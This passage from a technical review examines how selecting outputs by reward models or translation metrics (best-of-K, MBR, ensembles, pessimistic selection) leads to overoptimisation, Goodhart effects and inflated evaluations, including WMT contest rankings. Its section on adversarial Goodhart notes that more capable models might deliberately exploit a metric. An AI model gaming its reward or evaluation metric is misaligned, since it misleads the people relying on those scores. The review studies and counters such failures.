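where $g(u)$ is the average quality of candidates at percentile $u$. The factor $1 + K\log u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/K}$ and positive above it. At K = 16 the dividing line is the 94th percentile, so raising K moves probability from candidates below that line to candidates above it. Expected quality stops rising when the higher group is no longer better than the lower one, with each candidate weighted by how much its probability changes.

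Soft selection gives higher-scoring candidates a greater chance of being chosen. It works best at the strength where the covariance between score and quality within candidate sets averages zero, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. Favouring high scores more strongly than this makes the selected outputs worse on average.

HedgeTune can't estimate $g(u)$ from the metric's scores alone, because in the rare-fault table those scores are the same whether the overrated candidates are average or bad. It also needs measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues call this a main limitation and suggest calibrating with a language-model judge or a more compute-intensive reward model, in which case the chosen setting is limited by how accurately that judge or model measures quality.

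HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single turning point. As shown earlier, a curve can have more than one, so a root of the equation may be a minimum or the lower of two peaks. Plotting expected quality over the whole range of K takes little extra work and avoids the problem.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a metric they had deliberately made wrong at the top of its range. When the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft selection with the best $\beta$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-K from about K = 50. They then tested 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, AlpacaRM, which also served as the stand-in judge. Where quality rose and then fell, tuned soft selection kept it at its peak. Where a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was $\beta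 = 0$, which ignores the metric.

### Lowering the scores of unusual outputs

A metric may be reliable on typical outputs and unreliable on rare ones. "Caution", the method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowers the score of any candidate that looks unlike the model's usual responses. The program returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$s(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T(y)$ is a list of numbers that the reward model computes internally while processing the response $y$. $P$ is a small neural network trained to predict those numbers from typical responses. It predicts them well only for text like its training data, so its error measures how unusual a response is. $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. Training $P$ requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much compute as the original score.

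The paper tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates (K) per question, checking them against known answers. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best K and at K = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone: best K | K = 512 | Penalty alone: best K | K = 512 | Both: best K | K = 512 |
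|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at K = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper reports 15.5%, but this is a relative gain and seems to compare caution at its best K with the reward model at K = 512. The paper also describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with K, although the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

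On the two harder tests, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it, so these results are weak evidence that the penalty makes a reward model more useful. Without the reward model, the program returned the most typical response, much as MBR returns the candidate closest to the others.

Formatting may account for part of the gain. The instructions were to put the final answer after a particular marker. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long calculation that reached the wrong answer and did not follow the requested format. Caution moved it to 996th place. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th place to first. If the automatic marking depended on the format, preferring typical responses would help even where the reasoning was no better.

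The penalty works only if the predictor makes larger errors on unusual responses than on typical ones. A larger predictor had about half the error of a smaller one in predicting reward-model features, but accuracy at K = 512 was lower (80.2% compared with 82.2%). According to the paper, a strong predictor also does well on unusual responses, so its error no longer helps detect them. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also reduced accuracy at K = 512, from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight.

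The paper proves that caution beats best-of-K under strong assumptions. It represents each response as a list of normally distributed numbers and assumes that true quality depends linearly on a few features. The metric weights those features correctly but also includes irrelevant ones, and caution's penalty grows with the irrelevant part. As K grows, caution's advantage over best-of-K increases at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$, and its loss relative to perfect selection becomes a negligible share of the possible gain.

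But score and quality are jointly normal under these assumptions, as in the baseline model described earlier, so ordinary best-of-K also keeps improving. The theorem covers a metric that is too noisy, but not the case that motivated the method, in which quality falls.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, leave the scores alone and limit how far selection can move the outputs. Each candidate gets a weight that rises in a straight line above a threshold $t$ and is zero below it:

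$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(y) - t}{\tau}\right).$$

The developer sets $\tau$, and the program finds the $t$ at which the weights of K sampled candidates average 1. It then samples new candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it rejects K new candidates, it returns the next one without checking it. The method therefore generates up to about twice as many candidates as best-of-K.

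Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\tau = 0.2$. The threshold is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. If four equally common outputs with these scores were the only ones possible, the method's target probabilities for them would be 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. A larger $\tau$ would make these probabilities more even.

Linear weights are much safer than exponential ones when a few scores are extreme. In the rare-fault example with raw scores, soft selection returned a faulty output 71% of the time. Pessimistic selection, tuned to give ordinary outputs the same average score, would return one about 9% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that exponential weighting can fail to meet their guarantee whatever its setting.

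Their guarantee rests on two quantities. The first is $\varepsilon$, the metric's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs. The second is coverage, $C$, which measures how rare good outputs are. If the target is to choose at random from the best 1% of outputs, $C$ is 100. For best-of-K, the shortfall from the target is at most about

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K},$$

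ignoring constant factors, where scores and quality lie between 0 and $R$. The first term shrinks as K grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because selection finds more of the metric's errors. Since best-of-K can make an output up to K times as likely, the mean squared error among selected outputs can be K times its ordinary value. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.1 at K = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at K = 10,000.

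Pessimistic selection with the right $\tau$ has a shortfall of at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, however large K is. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in every case. Even with an ideal K, best-of-K can have a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is larger than $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. But best-of-K with a well-chosen K does nearly as well as pessimistic selection if no output is much more probable under the target than under the model.

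These worst-case results show that best-of-K fails for some combination of model and metric, but not that it will fail with a given reward model. The guarantee for large K also doesn't rule out a decline, since quality can start above the guaranteed level and then fall to it. The right $\tau$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers rarely know, so this method also needs calibration.

On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-K rose and then fell as K grew, while accuracy under pessimistic selection did not fall. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with this work, calls the method overly conservative and notes that it rarely beat best-of-K with a well-chosen K, because it penalises all unusual outputs equally, including unusually good ones.

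### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models may disagree about an output that only one of them overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

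Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and all give a second answer 5. Ranking by the mean selects the first answer, 5.2 to 5, because of one high score. Ranking by the lowest score selects the second, 5 to 4. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favours the second, because the first answer falls to 2.3 while the second stays at 5.

Coste's team ran the same kind of experiment as Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in judge. Their main ensemble had five members with 44 million parameters each. At K = 12,500, the outputs chosen by ensembles scored about 30% higher with the judge than those chosen by single reward models did on average. When the team randomly flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain was up to about 75%. With the flipped labels, quality still fell at high K when the ensemble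 used the mean, but not when it used either of the other two rules.

Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. The gains also remained when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the generator. An ensemble of five requires scoring each candidate five times and fine-tuning five models, though all of them can start from the same pretrained model.

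That shared start is also a weakness. The members in this experiment had the same pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. If all five have learned to overrate invented statistics, even the lowest score is too high and the variance is small, so none of the three rules can detect the error.

The normal model shows how quickly shared errors remove the benefit of averaging. Suppose each member has a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 with quality, so its error variance is 3 when the variance of quality is 1. If the errors of any two members have correlation $c$, the mean of $m$ members has error variance

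$$3\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right).$$

An ensemble of five metrics with independent errors raises the correlation with quality from 0.5 to 0.79. If the correlation between their errors is $c$ = 0.8, the ensemble reaches only 0.53, and adding more metrics cannot raise it above 0.54.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce the gaming of reward models but don't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution*. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the study also found that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately from a different random start. This takes far more compute than fine-tuning copies of one model.

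In *Scalable Ensembling*, the reward models in an ensemble share one network but have separate final layers, and each output receives the lowest of their scores. This takes only slightly more computation than a single reward model, but any error in the shared network can affect every member.

Random label flips probably make ensembles look better than they would with human labels. People's mistakes are partly systematic, such as a preference for long answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn the same preference, even if each was pretrained separately. The translation metrics in Kovacs and colleagues' rank average differed more from one another, since they included word-overlap formulas as well as neural networks with different training. This may be why combining them improved human ratings.

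### Filtering the comparisons in MBR

MBR can also fit the quirks of its similarity metric. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to remove those quirks from the comparisons before choosing a candidate. They put the similarity scores in a table with one row per candidate and one column per stand-in reference. Ordinary MBR returns the candidate whose row has the highest average.

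Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern has one number for every row and one for every column, and fills each cell with the product of its row and column numbers. The method standardises the scores, keeps the one to three strongest patterns, rebuilds the table from those alone, and chooses the row with the highest average as before.

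Keeping only the strongest pattern amounts to a weighted form of MBR. If $M_{ij}$ is the standardised score of candidate $i$ against reference $j$, the program ranks candidates by

$$\bar v \sum_j M_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the number that the pattern gives reference $j$ and $\bar v$ is the average of those numbers. References that fit the general pattern of agreement count for more, while an odd reference counts for little or even against the candidates it favours.

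The team tested this on English-to-German translation, with 256 candidates from a small 418-million-parameter model. Ordinary MBR with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points over the sampled baseline but lowered BLEU by 1.4. Compared with ordinary MBR, keeping one pattern lowered BLEURT by 1.0 point but raised BLEU by 0.56, with smaller gains on chrF, COMET, CometKiwi and BERTScore, a neural metric that compares words by meaning.

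The table shows the change in average standardised score relative to ordinary MBR, with 256 stand-in references. The average covers only the metrics not used for selection. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Metric used for selection | One pattern | Two patterns | Three patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
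| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |

BLEURT gave the largest gain, and BLEU gave none. The strongest pattern accounted for 76.5% of the variance in COMET's tables but only 48.4% in BLEU's, so discarding the rest loses more information with BLEU. In one case with BLEU, the filtered method translated "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?" into a German question about paying "duties or duties". The standardised scores measure differences between decoding methods, so +0.210 doesn't mean a gain of 0.21 standard deviations in the quality of a translation.

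The decomposition needs on the order of 17 million arithmetic steps for a 256-by-256 table. That is usually much less computation than 65,536 comparisons with a neural metric, though Soetedjo and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation.

They did no human evaluation, so the gains are hard to interpret. In Freitag and colleagues' study, MBR with BLEURT lowered BLEU by almost nine points, yet professional translators found fewer errors. A recovery in BLEU is therefore not good evidence of better translations. The method also can't remove a bias that affects most comparisons, because that bias becomes part of the strongest pattern. For example, if a metric hardly penalises a wrong year, filtering its scores won't increase that penalty.

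### Choosing K from a small human-rated sample

All of these methods have a setting that depends on how the metric fails on the task at hand, so a developer still needs human judgements. The simplest setting to calibrate is K itself. Rating every candidate would allow the averaging formula that Coste and colleagues used for their stand-in judge, but 200 prompts with 64 candidates each would need 12,800 ratings. The following procedure needs about 850:

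1. Take 200 prompts at random from those the system will face. Sample 64 candidates for each, keep them in the order of sampling, and score them all with the metric.
2. For each prompt, find the highest-scoring candidate among the first 1, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Add the greedy output as a baseline.
3. Have one person rate all the selected outputs for a prompt without knowing how they were chosen.
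4. Average the ratings for each K, and calculate the differences between values of K prompt by prompt.
5. Choose the smallest K that is not clearly worse than the best one, then measure its quality on new prompts.

Few ratings are needed because the same candidate often wins at more than one value of K. The winner among 16 candidates is one of the first four a quarter of the time, so the four values of K require an average of 3.25 different outputs per prompt. Adding the greedy output brings this to 4.25.

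Rating winners is also more informative than rating random candidates. At K = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time, but only about nine of 850 random candidates would score that high. HedgeTune would have to estimate the most important part of $g(u)$ from those nine.

Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale are as follows.

| Output | Average rating |
|---|---|
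| Greedy decoding | 4.70 |
| K = 1 | 4.50 |
| K = 4 | 4.85 |
| K = 16 | 5.02 |
| K = 64 | 4.93 |

The standard error of a difference is $s/\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences. If $s$ is 1.5 points for each comparison, 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.11 points and a 95% margin of error of about ±0.21 points.

K = 16 then beats greedy decoding by between 0.11 and 0.53 points. Its lead over K = 4 could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.38. The change from K = 16 to K = 64 lies between −0.30 and 0.12, so we can't tell from the ratings whether quality has peaked. If the true drop were 0.09, the developer would need about 1,100 prompts for the drop to be twice the standard error. K = 4 is a reasonable choice here, since it takes a quarter of the computation of K = 16 and makes rare faults less likely to appear.

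The highest of the four averages probably overstates quality, as in the GopherCite tests. If all four values of K were equally good and their errors were independent, the overstatement would be about one standard error. It is smaller here because the four values are tested on the same prompts and so share some of their error, and testing on new prompts in the last step removes it.

Small samples are even less informative about rare, serious faults. If none of the 200 outputs chosen at K = 4 has such a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, so these ratings can't rule out a fault that would affect 1 user in 100.

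## Goodhart's law and the evaluation of re-ranked systems

Most reports on re-ranked systems rely at least partly on automatic scores, often from the metric that chose the outputs or a closely related one. Such a score may only exaggerate an improvement, or it may rank the wrong system first. Which happens depends on how selection went wrong, and Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

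### The four forms and how well they fit

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus a normally distributed error, so selecting for a high score also tends to select for a high error. This is the winner's curse, and it describes ordinary re-ranking well. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric.

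*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the expected quality behind a noisy score. Using Bayes' rule corrects the reported gain, but it changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has variance 1. One candidate scores 3 above the mean with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 above the mean with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected qualities are 3/4 = 0.75 and 2/1.5 = 1.33 above the mean, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice.

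Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Sometimes the metric learned a simplified relation that was close enough for ordinary outputs, as with the reward model that keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. In other cases the relation itself changes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The Chinese text in Icelandic translations is similar, since CometKiwi's score means something different for a candidate in the wrong language.

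The extremal form of Goodhart's law also fits re-ranking well, although best-of-K can't make a very rare output common unless K is very large. A developer can therefore find most of the frequent extremal failures by reading outputs chosen at the K the system will use.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, raising pupils' grades does not teach them anything. Gao and colleagues describe how this can happen with reward models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its score then returns longer ones that are no better.

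Whether that happens in re-ranking depends on how the candidates differ. If some answers to a prompt are more informative than others, the longer ones are still better on average, and choosing by length helps. If all of them are equally informative, choosing by length gains nothing, because length and quality are unrelated within the prompt even though they correlate across the dataset. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a regressional or extremal failure, because re-ranking selects among answers without changing them. The causal form fits better when a developer notices that high-scoring answers are long and instructs the model to write more.

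Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be untrue, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A fixed model sampled without information about the metric is not such a party, because it produces the same distribution of candidates whichever metric ranks them. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak for such strategies, but they warned that more capable models might use them.

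The distinction is less clear if developers have already trained the model against the metric. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that the metric overrates, whether or not the model has any aim of its own. If training raises the frequency of an overrated fault from 1 in 1,000 candidates to 1 in 50, the chance that a pool of K = 16 candidates contains the fault rises from 1.6% to 28%. Developers can also be the other party. For example, contest entrants who expect an automatic ranking have a reason to choose outputs with the metrics that the ranking will use.

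These four forms describe causes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify failures by their result, calling Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. An evaluation has to distinguish both results from real improvement, and we can't do this using only the score from the metric that selected the outputs.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines "metric interference" as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose the outputs, as in re-ranking, and indirect when it influences training, for instance when it is used to select the training data.

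In their experiments, indirect interference did less damage. They used each of three QE metrics to select 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, then fine-tuned a small model on each selection. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But most of the metrics, including BLEU and usually chrF, scored filtering above random selection.

The metrics disagreed more after re-ranking. The team sampled 20 translations per segment from a 7-billion-parameter translation model and used MBR to choose among them. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese, where the effects were clearest.

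| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Selecting with COMET improved the COMET score by more than a point but lowered BLEURT and chrF. In the other three language directions tested, selecting with either COMET or BLEURT also improved the other's score. A developer who used one metric to check the other would have concluded from those three directions that re-ranking worked.

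Pombal and colleagues then compared scores segment by segment. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of segments. When they kept the small model and chose among its outputs with COMET, COMET rose and chrF fell for about a third of segments. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Between systems without interference, a gain of that size would normally mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

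A fall in chrF alone is weak evidence of harm, since word overlap also fell in Freitag's study when translations improved. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT's 2024 contest. They found a similar distortion, with COMET scores too high for translations it had been used to help select. The system without interference in that comparison was GPT-4, so some of the difference could come from the models rather than the selection.

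Selection weakens the correlation between score and quality even if the metric's errors are ordinary noise. In the normal model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 and K = 16, the winning scores fall in a narrow range near the top, while the winners' quality varies almost as much as that of random candidates. The correlation between score and quality therefore drops from 0.5 among random candidates to about 0.30 among the winners.

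### Why a second metric may not help

Using a different metric for evaluation works only if its errors are unrelated to those of the selecting metric. Suppose the scores $S_1$ (used for selection) and $S_2$ (used for evaluation) both have the error variance of 3 from the winner's-curse example, and their errors have correlation $c$. The expected gain on the second metric is then

$$E[S_2] = \frac{1 + 3c}{4}\,E[S_1].$$

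With K = 16, the first metric's score rises by 3.53 while quality rises by 0.88. If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, the second metric's score rises by 0.88 on average, matching the gain in quality. If $c$ = 0.8, it rises by 3.00, more than three times the true gain. Averaging over a larger test set makes this estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

Neural translation metrics usually have similar training data and architectures, so they are likely to share errors. In Pombal's experiments, selecting outputs with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way as selecting with COMET itself, though less strongly. The two metrics' segment-level scores had a correlation of 0.75.

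Language-model judges can also interfere with evaluation. When the team selected Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2, that judge's average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET and chrF scores fell. Selecting with another judge, InstructScore, produced the same pattern. Each judge also gave slightly higher scores to the translations the other had chosen, so agreement between two judges is not necessarily independent confirmation.

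### Adjusting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates what score the interfering metric would have given to a translation that it had not helped to choose:

1. Collect translations from a system that doesn't use re-ranking, and score them with the interfering metric and several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
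3. For the re-ranked system, replace the interfering metric's score with this prediction.

If a re-ranked translation scores 90 on COMET, but its scores on other metrics usually go with a COMET score of 84, its adjusted score is 84. The method needs no human ratings, but it can't remove an error that all the metrics share, because the other scores will also be too high.

The team tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 contest, where one entry had used COMET for MBR. That entry came first on every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. For each pair of systems that included this entry, the team calculated the confidence that one system was better, first from the human ratings and then from the metric, and compared the two. Perfect agreement scores 1.

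| Metric | All system pairs | High-quality systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to XCOMET or MetricX was no better than staying with COMET, which supports the warning about related metrics. Across all system pairs, MintAdjust's accuracy was only 0.0001 higher than unadjusted COMET's, although the paper presents it as more accurate than the other metrics. It was more accurate than COMET on seven language pairs, equal on two and less accurate on two. For English-to-Ukrainian, the adjustment lowered agreement with human ratings from 0.814 to 0.715, which cancelled almost all the gains on other language pairs.

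Other versions did better. The best reached 0.866, using only reference-based metrics and learning from all the other systems' translations. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 18 versions tested against the same human ratings. The correction may be useful for comparing strong systems, but it hasn't replaced human evaluation.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

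The organisers of WMT's 2025 contest combined five metrics into a ranking called AutoRank: CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, and GEMBA run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that used quality-estimation re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. People then judged selected systems in 16 language pairs.

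The largest discrepancy involved a system that apparently didn't use re-ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it joint first only for English-to-Italian and English-to-Korean. Its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA, and the organisers suggest that this explains the discrepancy. Contrary to Pombal's filtering results, interference through training can evidently be severe when the metric is itself the reward.

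Kaze-MT is a cleaner test of re-ranking because its developers did no training. The system, described in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025), sampled 512 Japanese-to-Chinese translations per paragraph from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It then returned the candidate with the best average rank on three QE metrics, including CometKiwi and a version of MetricX. Kaze-MT came fourth of 41 systems in AutoRank, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In the human evaluation, it ranked 8th to 13th, while those two ranked 3rd to 7th.

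Tan and Monz call this gap modest and suggest that the overlap between their selection metrics and AutoRank's may partly explain it. They also describe Kaze-MT as better than Mistral Medium, but the two did not differ significantly in the organisers' statistical test.

Seven other human-rated systems for this language pair used MBR, some of them with QE as well. The table gives each system's rank among the 18 machine systems that people judged, recalculated from the published scores.

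| System | AutoRank | CometKiwi-XL alone | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | 5 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Wenyiil | 7 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| CommandA-WMT | 8 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Kaze-MT | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| In2x | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10–11 |
| NTTSU | 9 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Yolu | 14 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Laniqo | 16 | 2 | 18 | 18 |

CometKiwi-XL's ranking of these eight systems is close to the reverse of the human ranking. It ranked Laniqo second, while human raters ranked it last. Across all 18 systems, the rank correlation between CometKiwi-XL and the human scores is about −0.1. Among the ten that didn't use MBR or QE re-ranking, it is about 0.4. These figures are rough because there are so few systems, but interference would produce this difference if several teams had selected outputs with CometKiwi or a closely related metric, as Kaze-MT's team did.

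The language-model judges agreed much better with human raters, with rank correlations of 0.95 for GPT-4.1 and 0.93 for Command A, compared with about 0.5 for XCOMET-XL and MetricX. This may be partly because fewer entrants had optimised against them. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used a GEMBA reward, ranked first with both judges but fourth among the machine systems with human raters.

On average, re-ranked systems placed slightly lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one, by about two places for Japanese-to-Chinese, one for English-to-Chinese and half a place for English-to-Japanese. Individual systems moved much further. For English-to-Japanese, In2x fell ten places and Algharb rose five. Algharb also came first with human raters for English-to-Chinese, ahead of every system without re-ranking. The entrants used different models and training methods, so the results can't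 show how much of any change in rank came from re-ranking. They do show that re-ranked systems can do very well with human raters, and that automatic scores don't distinguish those systems from the ones that do badly.

All five metrics can also fail together. For English to Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank again put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Algharb and Wenyiil, two re-ranked systems with very good automatic scores, received 3.2 and 1.4. GPT-4.1 had a much worse automatic score, but human raters gave it 77.0. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a failure similar to the one with Chinese output in the Icelandic experiment.

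The 2025 results leave out systems that AutoRank had already eliminated, some of which people might have rated highly. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously bad outliers. Human evaluation matters for newer methods too. In one 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues generated translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge both. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favour outputs from their own family. If this judge does, it will choose Gemini's translation too often, and another Gemini model used for later evaluation could approve the same mistakes.

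The order of the candidates also affects such judges. In Wu's English-to-Chinese test, swapping two translations changed the verdict of Gemini 3.5 Flash for 13.5% of pairs and that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash for about half. The team therefore compared each pair in both orders. The same precaution applies when a language model evaluates a finished system.

### Errors and biases of human judges

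Human ratings are the best available standard, but they can be very noisy. In WMT's 2025 contest, the correlation between two annotators' scores for the same translations ranged from 0.17 for English-to-Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. It was 0.23 for English-to-Chinese and 0.36 for English-to-Russian. Averaging two annotators helps. If their errors are independent and $r$ is the correlation between them, the average has a reliability of

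$$\frac{2r}{1 + r},$$

which is 0.37 for Chinese and 0.53 for Russian. Even a perfect metric could then correlate with the averaged ratings at no more than the square root of these values, 0.61 and 0.73.

This affects Wu and colleagues' test with eight translations per paragraph, which used human scores from the same contest. Noise in those scores may therefore explain some of the QE metrics' poor results, particularly for Chinese. It can't explain why language-model judges did better on the same data, so the comparison between metrics and judges is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

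Raters can agree closely without measuring fine differences in quality. The figure of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic probably reflects the large gap between translations in the right dialect and those in the wrong one. Two annotators who agree on the dialect could still disagree about which of two Egyptian translations reads better.

Annotators also make systematic mistakes. A researcher who re-examined some of the English-to-Serbian ratings at the WMT organisers' request found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as wrong, and gave such translations anything from 10 to 90 points. A comparison of two values of K could easily reflect differences between annotators unless the same person rates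 both sets of outputs.

Marking errors also gives no credit for especially good writing. When the researcher marked passages with unusually natural, idiomatic wording, GemTrans had the most, although it had finished in the middle of the official ranking and made many grammatical errors. Choosing outputs with a metric that favors lively style might therefore please readers without improving the official score.

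The choice of protocol can change whether a human evaluation finds a difference between systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared several human evaluations of the same eight translation systems. WMT's ESA ratings separated them into only two groups, one of which contained seven systems. A new set of ESA ratings separated them into six groups, and the paper's own protocol separated them into seven. Different protocols also ranked the systems differently. If a study reports that people found no significant difference between greedy decoding and re-ranking, its evaluation might therefore just have been too coarse to detect one.

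The most serious problem for re-ranking is a bias that raters share with the metric. In the earlier example of a metric that adds length to quality, choosing from 16 answers raised both quality and length by 1.25 standard deviations. If raters give half as much credit for length as for quality, they will report a gain of 1.88 instead of 1.25. If they give the same credit for length but none for quality, they will still report a gain of 0.63. Adding raters with the same bias would make these figures more precise but would not remove the bias.

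Convincing errors can also distort human evaluation. If raters accept false answers that come with a quotation, as GopherCite's did, they will also approve the choices of a reward model trained on their verdicts. The remedy is to ask for a different kind of judgement, such as the fact-checking in WebGPT's comparison with Reddit. Where length may sway raters, an evaluator can compare outputs of similar length or ask raters to judge accuracy separately from overall preference.

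### Publishing the best of many variants

Selection can also inflate a ranking that consists entirely of human votes. Chatbot Arena turns people's votes between pairs of anonymous models into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each chatbot from its wins and losses. On the usual scale, a lead of $d$ points means that the stronger model should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

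or about 57% of the time for a lead of 50 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one. Leaving out the other variants violates the scoring method's assumption that each model's results are an unbiased sample. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. The paper also reports that only a handful of companies knew about private testing, which gave them an advantage.

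This is best-of-K with models as the candidates and votes as the metric. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in the variants' measured scores. How much of this is luck can't be determined from the simulated figure alone. The table shows two possibilities with nearly the same total.

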